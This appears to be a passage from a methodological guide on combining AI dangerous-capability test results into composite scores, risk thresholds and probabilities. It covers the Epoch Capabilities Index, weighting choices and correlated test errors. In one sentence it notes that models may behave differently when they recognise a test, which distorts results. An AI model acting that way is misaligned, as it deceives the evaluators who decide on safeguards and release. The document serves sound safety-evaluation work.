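A percentage of questions answered correctly and a time horizon in hours can't be averaged until they are on a common scale. Suppose five models solve 2, 4, 8, 20 and 66 percent of a set of hacking tasks, and the alert threshold is 25 percent. The table shows their scores converted in four of the ways the handbook describes.

| Tasks solved (%) | Rank from the bottom | Standard score | Min-max score | Score divided by threshold |
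|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | −0.76 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.67 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| 8 | 3 | −0.50 | 0.09 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 4 | 0 | 0.28 | 0.80 |
| 66 | 5 | 1.93 | 1 | 2.64 |

Ranks discard the large gap between the top two models, but standard scores, which principal component analysis also starts from, keep it. Min-max scores run from 0 for the worst model to 1 for the best, so one extreme result can squeeze all the others together.

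Standard and min-max scores also depend on which models are in the table. Adding a sixth model that solves 98 percent of the tasks lowers the min-max score of the model at 20 percent from 0.28 to 0.19 and its standard score from 0 to −0.36, even though the 20 percent model's hacking ability hasn't changed. If evaluators used these scores for safety decisions, old models would look less dangerous every time a better one came out. Dividing by the threshold avoids this, because 20 percent is 0.80 of the threshold whatever other models can do.

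Scores need correcting for guessing and faulty questions before any of these conversions. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes rescaling scores so that random guessing is 0 and the highest attainable score is 1. On a test with four options per question, a raw score of 70 percent becomes (70 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 60 percent. The first version of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems, had errors in 43 percent of the problems in its three lower tiers. A model could therefore get at most 57 percent on those tiers, and a raw score of 40 percent becomes about 70 percent.

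### Grouping tests before averaging them

Suppose model A scores 0.8 on each of three cyber tests and 0.2 on one biology test, while model B scores 0.5 on each cyber test and 0.7 on the biology test. A plain average of the four tests puts A first, at 0.65 to 0.55. If the evaluator averages within each domain and then averages the two domains, B comes first, at 0.60 to 0.50.

The plain average gives hacking three times the weight of biology only because there happen to be three cyber tests, and here the second and third repeat the first exactly. The OECD notes the same problem in comparisons of countries, where weighting every variable equally favors whichever dimension has the most variables.

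Averaging by domain makes the composite depend more on the single biology test. If every test has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard deviation of the composite's error rises from 0.025 to 0.029. This small increase is worth accepting to remove the triple count, though it would be larger if the biology test were much noisier than the others.

The evaluator still has to decide which indicators belong in a group, and can't do so from correlation alone. The handbook describes an index of how ready businesses are for the internet, in which the share of firms that used the internet and the share that had a website had a correlation of 0.88. The two indicators might be duplicates, or they might measure different stages of adopting a technology, in which case each deserves full weight. The OECD advises looking at what the indicators measure as well as at the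 statistics.

Scores on tests of finding a software flaw and of writing code to exploit it may correlate strongly, but an attacker may need both skills. Evaluators would do better to group tests first by harm, then by step within the harm, and to merge them only when they cover the same step.

### Choosing the weights

If biology has weight w and cyber has the rest, model A's composite score is 0.8 − 0.6w and model B's is 0.5 + 0.2w. B ranks as more dangerous when w is above 0.375. Below that, A does, so an evaluator who can justify a biology weight of 0.3 can also justify ranking A as more dangerous.

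Taking the weights from the data, for instance from the first principal component, avoids arguments about them but is a poor choice for dangerous capabilities. An indicator that doesn't move with the others gets little weight, which the OECD lists among the method's weaknesses. That indicator may be the one that gives warning. In the previous section's example of three cyber tests and one biology test, biology would get about 13 percent of the total weight, compared with 25 percent in a plain average.

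Evaluators can instead ask experts to divide, say, 100 points among the indicators. According to the handbook, this works for up to 10 or 12 indicators; beyond that, the task becomes too taxing. Weighting by data quality favours whatever is easy to measure, although it sounds more objective. In AI testing, it would favour question sets over laboratory trials with few participants, even though the trials are a much closer proxy for the harm.

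Experts may also misunderstand the weights they are agreeing to. In a weighted average, the weights determine how much of a rise in one indicator offsets a fall in another. If cyber has a weight of 0.6 and biology 0.4, a 10-point rise in cyber cancels a 15-point fall in biology. Someone who says that cyber is "somewhat more important" has probably not thought about that trade, and might reject it. It helps to show experts pairs of invented models that the proposed weights would score equally, and to ask whether they consider them equally dangerous.

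### Combining the indicators

In a plain or weighted average, strength in one place makes up for weakness in another. Other rules limit this. The geometric mean multiplies n scores together and takes the nth root, so one low score pulls the result down sharply. An evaluator can also take the lowest score or the highest. The rules disagree about A and B:

| Rule | A | B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
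| Average of all four tests | 0.65 | 0.55 | A |
| Average of the two domain scores | 0.50 | 0.60 | B |
| Geometric mean of the domain scores | 0.40 | 0.59 | B |
| Lower domain score | 0.20 | 0.50 | B |
| Higher domain score | 0.80 | 0.70 | A |

Combining dangerous-capability scores with a geometric mean across domains would be a bad mistake, because a model with a perfect hacking score and no knowledge of biology would get zero, the same as a harmless model. When countries are scored, the usual worry is a low score, such as poor schools behind a strong economy, but with dangerous capabilities the worry is often a high score in one domain.

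Within a single attack, the attacker may need every step to succeed, so the composite should give more weight to the lowest scores. Suppose a model scores 0.9 on getting into a network, 0.9 on moving through it and 0.1 on doing damage there. The average is 0.63, which exaggerates the danger if all three steps are necessary and the attacker can't do the last one without help. The geometric mean is 0.43 and the minimum is 0.1. If the scores were independent probabilities of success, the chance of completing all three steps would be their product, about 8 percent. Any of these lower values suits the steps of one attack better than the maximum, which is appropriate for separate routes to harm. If the attacker has the skill the model lacks, the weak step should be left out of the calculation.

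The OECD also describes rules that count wins and ignore their size. An evaluator compares two models test by test and adds up the weights of the tests each one wins. If the tests have equal weights, A beats B three to one, so the method doesn't correct for double-counting, but the two tie if the domains have equal weights instead. This kind of method keeps a huge lead on one test from cancelling losses elsewhere. However, the ranking it produces doesn't show how far any model is from a threshold.

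### Handling missing results

Hardly any model has results for every test, and the right way to handle a missing result depends on why it is missing. A server failure leaves gaps at random. If a developer skips the expensive tests for its small models, the gaps depend on model size, which the evaluator knows and can adjust for. The worst case is a gap that depends on the missing result itself, as when a developer runs a test and publishes the result only if it is good. The OECD notes that no statistical test can detect this last pattern, although most methods of filling gaps assume it is absent.

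Suppose model A had never taken the biology test. Averaging its remaining scores would give it 0.80, compared with B's 0.60, because the average would leave out A's weakest domain. Dropping every model with a missing score would be statistically safer if the gaps were random, but it could leave almost no models.

Filling the gap with a single estimate, such as the biology score of a similar model, makes the result look more certain than it is. Multiple imputation fills the gap several times with different plausible values, which keeps the uncertainty visible. If A's biology score could plausibly be 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, its composite could be 0.45, 0.55 or 0.65. A ranks above B in only one of these three cases, so the evaluator should say that the order is unknown.

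When a test score is missing, it also makes sense for a safety decision to calculate the composite using the highest plausible value for that score. If the result would cross a threshold, the evaluator needs to run the missing test. If the score is missing because the model refused, this means testing a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

### Testing how much the choices matter

No single rule is correct, so evaluators should recompute the composite with other reasonable rules. They can leave out one indicator at a time, change the scale, fill in missing values differently and vary the weights. The OECD distinguishes uncertainty analysis, which measures how much the results change, from sensitivity analysis, which identifies which choice changes them most. For A and B, changing only the rule moves A's score from 0.20 to 0.80.

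A popular test is to weight the indicators randomly, as Sha and Zhao did on a public leaderboard. The evaluator draws a number between 0 and 1 for each indicator, divides each by the total to get the weights, recalculates the composite, and repeats this thousands of times.

Random weights can reproduce the fault they are meant to expose. If the evaluator draws a separate weight for each of the four tests, B comes first in only about 18 percent of draws, which makes A's lead look fairly robust. But in most of those draws the three cyber tests together still outweigh the biology test, just as they do in the plain average. If the evaluator draws one weight for cyber and one for biology, B comes first in 70 percent. The evaluator therefore has to group the tests by domain before drawing the weights.

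After these checks, the evaluator should return to the separate scores to see what contributes most to each model's total. If a composite rises by five points because of one test, the evaluator should examine that test before reporting a trend.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Averages work best when all the models have taken the same tests. That is impossible over several years, because evaluators drop saturated benchmarks and the newest ones are far too hard for old models. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the problem by estimating each benchmark's difficulty at the same time as each model's capability. It uses item response theory, which FUSE applied to individual questions, but with whole benchmarks in place of questions. The expected score is

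score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. With a slope of 2, the formula gives:

| Capability | Benchmark of difficulty 1.0 | Benchmark of difficulty 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 88% | 27% |
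| 2.5 | 95% | 50% |

The same improvement in the model adds 7 points on the easier benchmark and 23 on the harder one. Someone who looked only at the easier benchmark might conclude that progress was slowing.

The slope determines how quickly the score rises around the 50 percent point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index's current scale, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. As the ECI rises from 140 to 150, the expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI separates models well in that range but poorly outside it.

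A benchmark's score rises steeply with capability when its questions are similar in difficulty. A benchmark with a wide spread of difficulty responds over a longer range, but *A benchmark is a sensor* points out that it has few questions at any one level, so its results there are noisy.

Shared benchmarks let us compare models even when those models were never tested on the same benchmark as each other. If every slope is 2, an old model that gets 50 percent on an easy benchmark has a capability equal to that benchmark's difficulty. A newer model gets 88 percent on the easy benchmark and 27 percent on a hard one, which places its capability 1 unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 0.5 units below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 1.5 units more difficult than the easy one. If the newest model gets 50 percent on the hard benchmark, it is 1.5 units more capable than the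 old model. In practice, a computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

Ho and colleagues first did this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, using 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about 19 percent of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They fit the scores without release dates or training compute, so they didn't assume the steady rise in capability that they found over time.

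One check on the capability scores is to compare them with METR's time horizons. A line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon, fitted on about 60 percent of the models that had both measures, accounted for 85 percent of the variation among the rest (R² = 0.85). Eighteen single benchmarks had enough models in common with METR's data for the same comparison, and their median R² was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models, and a high R² is much easier to get with so few.

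The comparison supports the index as a summary of performance on tests, but it is weak evidence about harm because time horizons are also test results. It would be harder to repeat today, since METR's time horizons are now one of the benchmarks in the index. The OECD recommends removing a measure from a composite before correlating the two, so that the measure's inclusion doesn't contribute to the correlation.

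By September 2026 the index covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks, some of which are old and new versions of the same test. Epoch AI takes each model's best score across settings, such as different amounts of thinking, to capture the most it can do. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) made the fit Bayesian to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The fit now produces a range of plausible capabilities for each model instead of one best value.

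Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score at 130 and GPT-5's at 150, so these two scores have no uncertainty, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. The highest score reported by November was 174, for Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That score is meaningful only in comparison with others, and it places Claude Fable 5.2 further above GPT-5 than GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the index was new, a rise of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon.

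### What the fit does not solve

The ECI adjusts for the difficulty of benchmarks but not for their similarity, so many similar benchmarks pull the scale towards whatever they have in common. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two equally difficult halves would be essentially the same as doubling its weight, even though the split adds no new questions. The three cyber tests in the earlier example would cause the same problem.

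Epoch AI found that rank correlations between the ECI and its component benchmarks range from 0.46 to 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Some correlation is inevitable because each benchmark helps determine the index. A model's ECI is a good guide to its rank on some benchmarks but a weak guide on others, so evaluators concerned about a skill that the index tracks weakly or doesn't cover need to test it separately.

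Hacking is a serious case of this, because the general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. A model could become much better at writing exploits while its ECI barely moved. Epoch AI warns that specialised models may get low scores for the same reason, even if they are very capable in their own field.

The units are a separate problem. Moving the zero point or changing the size of a unit is harmless, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but the choice of curve changes the relative sizes of improvements. On the logistic curve, a model has to improve slightly more to get from 90 to 99 percent (2.4 units with a slope of 1) than from 50 to 90 percent (2.2 units). On the cumulative normal curve, getting from 90 to 99 percent takes less improvement (1.04 units) than getting from 50 to 90 (1.28). The two curves look almost alike on a chart, and switching between them would change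 the ranking of models little. But a claim that progress has sped up by a certain percentage depends on the sizes of these steps, and evaluators can't tell from benchmark scores alone which sizes are right.

Results near 100 percent are especially awkward because small differences between them imply large differences in capability. Epoch AI lowers perfect scores to 99.9 percent because its statistical model can't handle exactly 100. With ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, a score of 99.9 percent taken alone would imply a capability about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while a cut-off of 99 percent would imply about 22. The actual effect should be smaller, though not zero, because the full fit also draws on other benchmarks and an AI model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent to appear in the index. Tim H (2026) criticises the new method on this point in *Epoch's newly Bayesian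 ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*.

The newest benchmarks have few high scores to fit, so Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of those benchmarks. Each new score can also shift the whole fit slightly, so a model's ECI may change even when nobody has retested it. An evaluator who sets a limit in ECI points should keep a copy of the data and the fit, and recalculate the limit whenever the index changes.

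The index also can't be better than the scores that go into it, and developers can inflate those scores by training for particular benchmarks or publishing only their best results. Epoch AI counters selective publication by including its own tests and independent leaderboards. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models train for benchmarks more aggressively. If they do, the gap between open and proprietary models is wider than the index shows.

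### Using more than one axis

A single number can't represent some patterns of results. Most people do very well on abstract visual puzzles and poorly on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. In the ECI formula, a test-taker with higher capability has a higher expected score on every benchmark. If people rank above such a model, the formula wrongly predicts that they will also beat it at science, and if they rank below it, the formula wrongly predicts that they will lose at puzzles.

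Models differ from one another in similar ways, though less sharply. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering benchmark, than its overall capability predicted. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Gemini models did better. Burnham's "Claudiness" component reflects much the same contrast.

The natural extension gives each model several abilities and each benchmark a separate loading for each of them. With two axes, the formula becomes

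score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d))),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, a₁ and a₂ show how strongly the benchmark depends on each, and d sets its difficulty. Suppose θ₁ is puzzle-solving and θ₂ is scientific knowledge. A person with abilities of 3 and 0 would beat a model with 1 and 3 on a benchmark that depends only on θ₁, and lose to it on one that depends only on θ₂. Neither result needs explaining away as noise.

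A four-axis version of the ECI covers abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agent tasks, and older question-answering tests. Frontier models are ahead of every human group in the data on the science axis, but human experts still lead on the puzzle axis. Showing these results separately is far more useful to an evaluator than charting when a single score crosses a supposed "human level".

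But extra axes need far more data. The table behind the four-axis version is only about 6 percent full, and many combinations of abilities and loadings fit it almost equally well. Repeated runs produced different axes until the builders added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as other people at everything and that newer models in a family tend to be better than older ones. These assumptions are reasonable for describing general progress, but the second is a little worrying for safety work because it makes the estimates for a newly released model with few scores depend partly on its predecessors' abilities.

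The axes also may not match any harm. The fit finds skills that distinguish the models in the table, and people name them afterwards. An axis named "agent tasks" could cover both office work and breaking into networks. Within each benchmark, the formula still lets one ability make up for another, as an average does. A safety team concerned about cyberattacks and pathogens would do better to define those domains first and then collect tests for them.

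### Averages, maxima, domain scores and profiles

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* is a simpler way to separate skills. It keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general fit but re-estimates each model's capability using only benchmarks from one domain, such as mathematics or software engineering. A model needs results on at least two benchmarks in the domain. A model with a general ECI of 155 and a mathematics ECI of 160 does as well in mathematics as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 160. The cybersecurity version has to add 34 benchmarks from outside the general index.

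Evaluators can use these domain scores to find where a model is unusually strong for its general level. The scores can't show whether models have improved faster at mathematics than at software engineering over the years, because the method scales every domain to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. To measure long-run growth in one domain, evaluators would have to go back to the separate benchmarks.

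Three more invented models show how the different summaries affect a safety decision. The alert threshold is 0.75 in both domains.

| Model | Cyber | Biology | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| R | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The average makes P and Q look equally dangerous and R much more so, but only P has crossed a threshold. A developer that relied on the average could release P without further testing because its weak knowledge of biology lowers its score. That would be a mistake, since a model doesn't need to know biology to help someone break into a computer network.

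The maximum flags P. Using it is equivalent to giving each model the weights that make it look most dangerous, which always means putting all the weight on its highest score. The handbook describes a method that likewise gives each country its own weights. The maximum suits an alarm because strength in one domain is enough to trigger it. Scores must be comparable across domains, so the evaluator should first divide each score by its domain's threshold.

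A maximum is also sensitive to noise. Suppose a model's true score is 0.5 in every domain and each test has an independent random error of 0.05. The highest of four results will be about 0.55 on average, and the highest of ten about 0.58. As the evaluator adds domains, false alarms become more common even if the model is no more dangerous. Noise inflates the maximum of domain averages less than the maximum of all individual tests, and rerunning the highest-scoring test is an easy check.

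The maximum for R is 0.7, which triggers no alarm even though R is close to both thresholds. To see that R is close to both, the evaluator needs the unaggregated profile, which lists the score in each domain. FUSE uses a profile for the stages of misuse. A profile keeps all the information that an average or maximum would discard, but the developer still needs a rule for making a decision from it, and should fix that rule in advance.

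For tracking progress, a composite like the ECI is the best of these tools. Errors on individual benchmarks partly cancel out, and the scale can still register improvement after old tests saturate. Researchers who study whether AI is improving faster than before want a model's strengths to offset its weaknesses, because they are asking about overall performance. They should still publish the score's uncertainty and repeat the analysis with different sets of benchmarks.

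For a safety decision, it is better to have a separate score and threshold for each harm, with a written rule that crossing any one threshold is enough to trigger closer tests. The general composite can help evaluators decide when to run the dangerous-capability tests. A new model scoring well above its predecessor on the ECI is a good reason to repeat them early, but a small rise does not justify skipping them.

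## Judging whether a threshold is crossed from several correlated tests

A composite score or profile summarises a model's test results but does not give the probability that the model has crossed a capability threshold. Evaluators can estimate that probability by starting with a prior, which is their estimate before the tests, and updating it with each result. The arithmetic is simple, but the estimate will be badly wrong if several tests share an error and the evaluator counts each result as independent evidence.

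### Updating on a test result

The strength of a result as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is if the model has the capability than if it lacks it. Suppose 80 percent of models with the capability succeed at a test, and 20 percent of models without it succeed too, perhaps through a shortcut. A success (a positive result) then has a likelihood ratio of 80/20, or 4. A failure has a ratio of 20/80, or 0.25. Bayes' rule gives the update:

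odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio.

A prior of 10 percent is odds of 1 to 9. One positive test with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises the odds to 4 to 9, a probability of 31 percent. Three such tests have a combined ratio of 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, which raises the odds to 64 to 9 and the probability to 88 percent.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the tests are conditionally independent, meaning that once a model's true capability is known, the result of one test gives no information about the others. If all three successes came from the same leaked answers, the second and third would add no evidence, and the probability would still be 31 percent.

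Treating related evidence as independent is called correlation neglect. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which people did this systematically, and works out the consequences for someone who receives advice from an AI system. If the advice partly rests on facts the person already knew, the person counts those facts twice, and can then make worse decisions than without the advice, even though it contains new information. This is a theoretical result about AI advice, not safety testing, but a release committee could make the same mistake with a red-team report written by people who had already read the benchmark scores. The committee could also set a high prior because of those scores and then count them again as test results.

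The ratios are uncertain. To measure one, an evaluator needs models known to have the capability, and for the most dangerous capabilities there may be none. Experts then have to estimate the ratios, and usually the prior as well. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods for AI because they combine expert judgement with limited data and can be updated continually. But the result can depend heavily on the experts' estimates. With ratios of 2 instead of 4, three independent positives would give a probability of 47 percent, and with ratios of 8 they would give 98 percent.

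### A correction for correlated errors

An exact correction for correlated errors exists under the following simplifying assumptions. Each test gives a score that is normally distributed around one average for models with the capability and a lower average for models without it. All the tests have the same two averages and the same variance, and the errors of every pair of tests have the same correlation, ρ. The variance and the correlation don't depend on whether the model has the capability.

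For a single score x, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

d(x − m)/σ²,

where d is the distance between the two averages, m is the point halfway between them and σ² is the variance. Suppose models without the capability average 40, models with it average 60, and the standard deviation is 12. A score of 60 gives 20 × 10/144, or 1.39, which is the logarithm of 4.

With n tests, the evaluator can apply the same formula to the average score, which under these assumptions contains all the relevant information. The variance of the sum of the scores consists of n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

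σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n.

Putting this in place of σ² in the formula for a single score gives

log of the combined ratio = (sum of the separate logs) / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For three tests whose errors have a correlation of 0.8, the divisor is 1 + 2 × 0.8, or 2.6. The natural logarithm of 64 is 4.16, and dividing it by 2.6 gives 1.60, so the combined ratio is about 5 instead of 64. With a 10 percent prior, this raises the probability to about 35 percent.

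| Correlation of errors | Divisor | Effective number of tests | Probability after three positives (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 88 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 68 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 47 |
| 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 35 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 31 |

The effective number of tests is n divided by the divisor. It resembles the effective dimensionality of a table of scores, but it depends only on how the tests' errors are correlated. As n grows, it approaches 1/ρ, so when the correlation ρ is 0.5, even a hundred tests provide less information than two independent ones.

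Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply this formula to AI systems that audit other AI systems. They cite a study in which nine language-model judges from seven model families provided only about two independent votes. The formula gives that result when the average correlation is about 0.44. Evaluators who use language models to score open-ended answers should therefore not expect a larger panel of judges to remove most of the scoring error.

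The single-divisor correction for correlation is only approximate for pass-or-fail tests, though it can be close. Suppose the prior probability that a model has crossed the threshold is 10 percent, and each of three tests has an 80 percent detection rate and a 20 percent false alarm rate. Suppose also that all three tests give the same result in 80 percent of cases and that their errors are otherwise independent. After three positives, the exact probability that the model has crossed the threshold is 34 percent. If the tests differ in accuracy, or some pairs share more error than others, the evaluator needs the full table of variances and correlations instead of a single divisor.

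### Correlation given the true capability

In these formulas, ρ is the correlation between tests among models with the same true capability, not the correlation across all models that evaluators use to find overlapping benchmarks. Two accurate tests will agree across all models because both track the capability, and that agreement is no reason to discount either test.

The invented tests below show how different the two correlations can be. Half of the models have the capability, and both pairs of tests have the same correlation across all models.

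| | Two accurate tests | Two poor tests with a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| Capable models that succeed (%) | 90 | 60 |
| Incapable models that succeed (%) | 10 | 40 |
| Correlation across all models | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Correlation given the true capability | 0 | 0.63 |
| Likelihood ratio of two successes | 81 | 1.6 |

Two successes on the accurate tests are very strong evidence, while two on the poor tests are barely stronger evidence than one, which has a ratio of 1.5. The 0.64 alone does not distinguish these cases, and using it as ρ for the accurate tests would be a serious mistake.

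The conditional correlation is hard to estimate because the evaluator doesn't know the models' true capability. Comparing models with similar general capability helps only a little, because they may still differ in their ability to write exploits, and scores on two good exploit tests should then still be correlated.

A better approach is to test one model repeatedly, because its capability stays the same as long as its weights do. Repeated runs with the same set-up reveal random error, but they can't reveal an error that affects every run, such as a prompt that always confuses the model. The evaluator can look for those errors by varying the scaffold. Suppose one model gets these scores:

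| Scaffold | Exploit test (%) | Network test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25 |
| 2 | 35 | 30 |
| 3 | 50 | 55 |
| 4 | 55 | 50 |

The correlation is 0.93, and none of it can come from differences in the model's capability. An evaluator who had run both tests on scaffold 1 would have got two low scores with largely the same cause. Four scaffolds are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but enough to show that the tests aren't independent.

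Separate teams can make their tests more independent by choosing their own prompts, tools and scoring methods, but their errors may still be correlated. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe an experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of a program to one specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The later theoretical explanation for such results was that some inputs are hard for everyone. Separate teams also test the same model, so they share any error that comes from the model itself.

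Evaluators will rarely get a precise ρ from any of this, so trying several plausible values is more realistic. If the developer would strengthen its safeguards at any probability above 30 percent, every row of the earlier table leads to the same decision. If it would do so only above 50 percent, the evaluator needs to learn more about the shared errors.

### Where shared errors come from

Most shared errors come from the way evaluators prepare and run the tests, so evaluators can do something about them.

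| Source | Usual effect on scores | Ways to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Lowers them | Give separate teams time to get the most out of the model |
| Refusals | Lowers them | Test a version that almost never refuses |
| Common scaffold | Lowers them if a tool fails | Use a second scaffold and a harmless control task |
| Contaminated data | Raises them | Add private questions |

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, which can distort the results of many tests in the same way.

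Weak elicitation is a particular concern. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), Jackson, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, note that tests often underestimate what a model can do for determined attackers, who combine its output with their existing tools. If evaluators leave those tools out of every test, all the results will underestimate the danger.

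Errors that lower scores make failures less informative, and errors that raise scores do the same for successes. Three successes on private tasks may therefore be nearly independent evidence even if three failures on the same tasks would not be. The simple divisor can't represent this difference because it uses the same correlation whether or not the model has the capability.

### Why several failures may reassure little more than one

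A Bayesian network can represent the asymmetry. It is a diagram of variables in which an arrow runs from one variable to another that depends on it, together with the probabilities for each. Here, every test depends on both the model's capability and the quality of the elicitation:

```
Model has the capability ──┬──> Test 1 <──┬── Elicitation was weak
                           ├──> Test 2 <──┤
                           └──> Test 3 <──┘
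```

Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the model has the capability and, separately, a 30 percent chance that the elicitation was weak. A model without the capability always fails. A capable model fails each test 10 percent of the time with good elicitation and always fails with weak elicitation. The chance that a capable model fails all of k tests is then

0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1^k.

The probability that a model with the capability fails every test is 37 percent for one test, 30.7 percent for two and 30.07 percent for three. The next table shows the probability that a model has the capability after it has failed every test. In the last column, a different team handles elicitation for each test, and each team has an independent 30 percent chance of eliciting the capability weakly.

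| Failed tests | Same elicitation for all (%) | Separate elicitation for each (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.7 | 13.7 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 11.4 | 2.1 |

When all three tests use the same elicitation, the two extra failures lower the probability by only 2.3 percentage points. More failures could never bring it below 11.4 percent, because they can't rule out the shared cause. An evaluator who treated the three tests as independent would report 2.1 percent, less than a fifth of the correct figure.

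Suppose the evaluator instead runs only one test but confirms that the elicitation was good. A single failure then lowers the probability to 4.1 percent, which is more reassuring than any number of failures with the elicitation unchecked. The evaluator can check the elicitation with a harmless control task.

Reliability engineers have long used this kind of model for backup systems that can fail together, and they call the share of failures with a common cause the beta factor. In the example, weak elicitation accounts for 0.30/0.37, or 81 percent, of the capable model's failures on a single test. Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the model to AI auditors that share components with the systems they audit, and likewise conclude that adding similar auditors cannot reduce missed faults below the common-cause share.

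Assuming that weak elicitation always hides the capability is extreme. If weak elicitation instead made a capable model fail each test 90 percent of the time, three failures would leave an 8.6 percent probability that the model has the capability. Extra tests would then help somewhat more, but they would still be far less reassuring than they appear.

### Choosing a decision rule

Developers often want a simpler rule than a probability calculation, such as responding to any positive result. Suppose each of three tests detects 80 percent of capable models and falsely flags 10 percent of the others. In the middle column below, the tests all give the same result half of the time and are otherwise independent, which makes the correlation of their errors 0.5. Each cell lists the detection rate, then the false alarm rate.

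| Rule | Independent errors (%) | Correlation of 0.5 (%) | Total dependence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any positive | 99.2 / 27.1 | 89.6 / 18.6 | 80 / 10 |
| At least two positives | 89.6 / 2.8 | 84.8 / 6.4 | 80 / 10 |
| All three positive | 51.2 / 0.1 | 65.6 / 5.1 | 80 / 10 |

If the errors are independent, the choice of rule matters a great deal. "Any positive" misses only the capable models that all three tests miss, or 0.2³ = 0.8 percent of them, but it also flags 1 − 0.9³ = 27.1 percent of incapable models. If the errors are totally dependent, the three tests are equivalent to one, and all three rules give the same result. A developer that ran its tests on one scaffold could therefore believe it would catch 99 percent of dangerous models when it would catch closer to 80 percent.

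The choice also depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If 10 of 100 models have the dangerous capability and the tests are independent, the "any positive" rule would miss 0.08 capable models and raise 24.4 false alarms on average. Requiring two positives would miss 1.04 and raise 2.5. "Any positive" is therefore the better rule if missing a capable model is more than about 23 times as harmful as a false alarm.

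It is very plausible that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm when an alarm only means a few more weeks of testing. This is less clear when an alarm delays a release by months. Staff may also start to ignore alarms if too many are false. Missing a dangerous model does the most harm when the developer publishes the weights.

A developer that has estimated the probability that the threshold has been crossed can use a more general rule. It should act whenever that probability exceeds F/(F + M), where F is the loss from a false alarm and M is the loss from a miss. If M is 23 times F, the developer should act when the probability is above 4.2 percent.

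The calculation also shows a weakness of the "any positive" rule. If these tests are independent, one positive and two negatives have a combined likelihood ratio of 8 × 0.222 × 0.222, or 0.4. This lowers a 10 percent prior to 4.2 percent, so the rule triggers an alarm even when the combined evidence makes the capability less likely. But if weak elicitation caused both negatives, they provide almost no evidence against the capability, and the positive alone raises the probability to 47 percent. The sensible response to such a split is to read the transcripts of the successful test and repeat the failed ones with better elicitation.

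"Any positive" is therefore a good rule for deciding when to run closer tests. To judge whether the model has crossed the capability threshold, it is better to estimate the probability that it has, state how much error the tests might share, and show whether changing that assumption would change the decision.

### Risk models built on benchmark scores

The risk of harm depends on attackers and their targets as well as on the model's capability, so even a good estimate of capability isn't enough to determine it. SaferAI has tried to connect benchmark scores to harm by asking experts what the scores imply.

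*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) is a pilot study of one step in an attack on a large company, creating and deploying malware. Forecasters in another study had put a criminal group's chance of success at 25 percent without a language model. Cybersecurity experts then considered five Cybench tasks of increasing difficulty and estimated, for each one, the group's chance of success if that were the hardest task its model could solve. They gave 30 to 35 percent for the models of the time, and 40 to 65 percent for a model that could solve all of Cybench.

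The wide range came largely from a disagreement between two discussion groups. One group thought that a model able to solve such hard puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other thought that isolated puzzles are weak evidence about the messy work of building real malware. On the fourth task, the three remaining experts in the first group gave final estimates of 55 to 60 percent and the two remaining in the other group gave 33 percent, so the average of 48 percent didn't match any expert's estimate.

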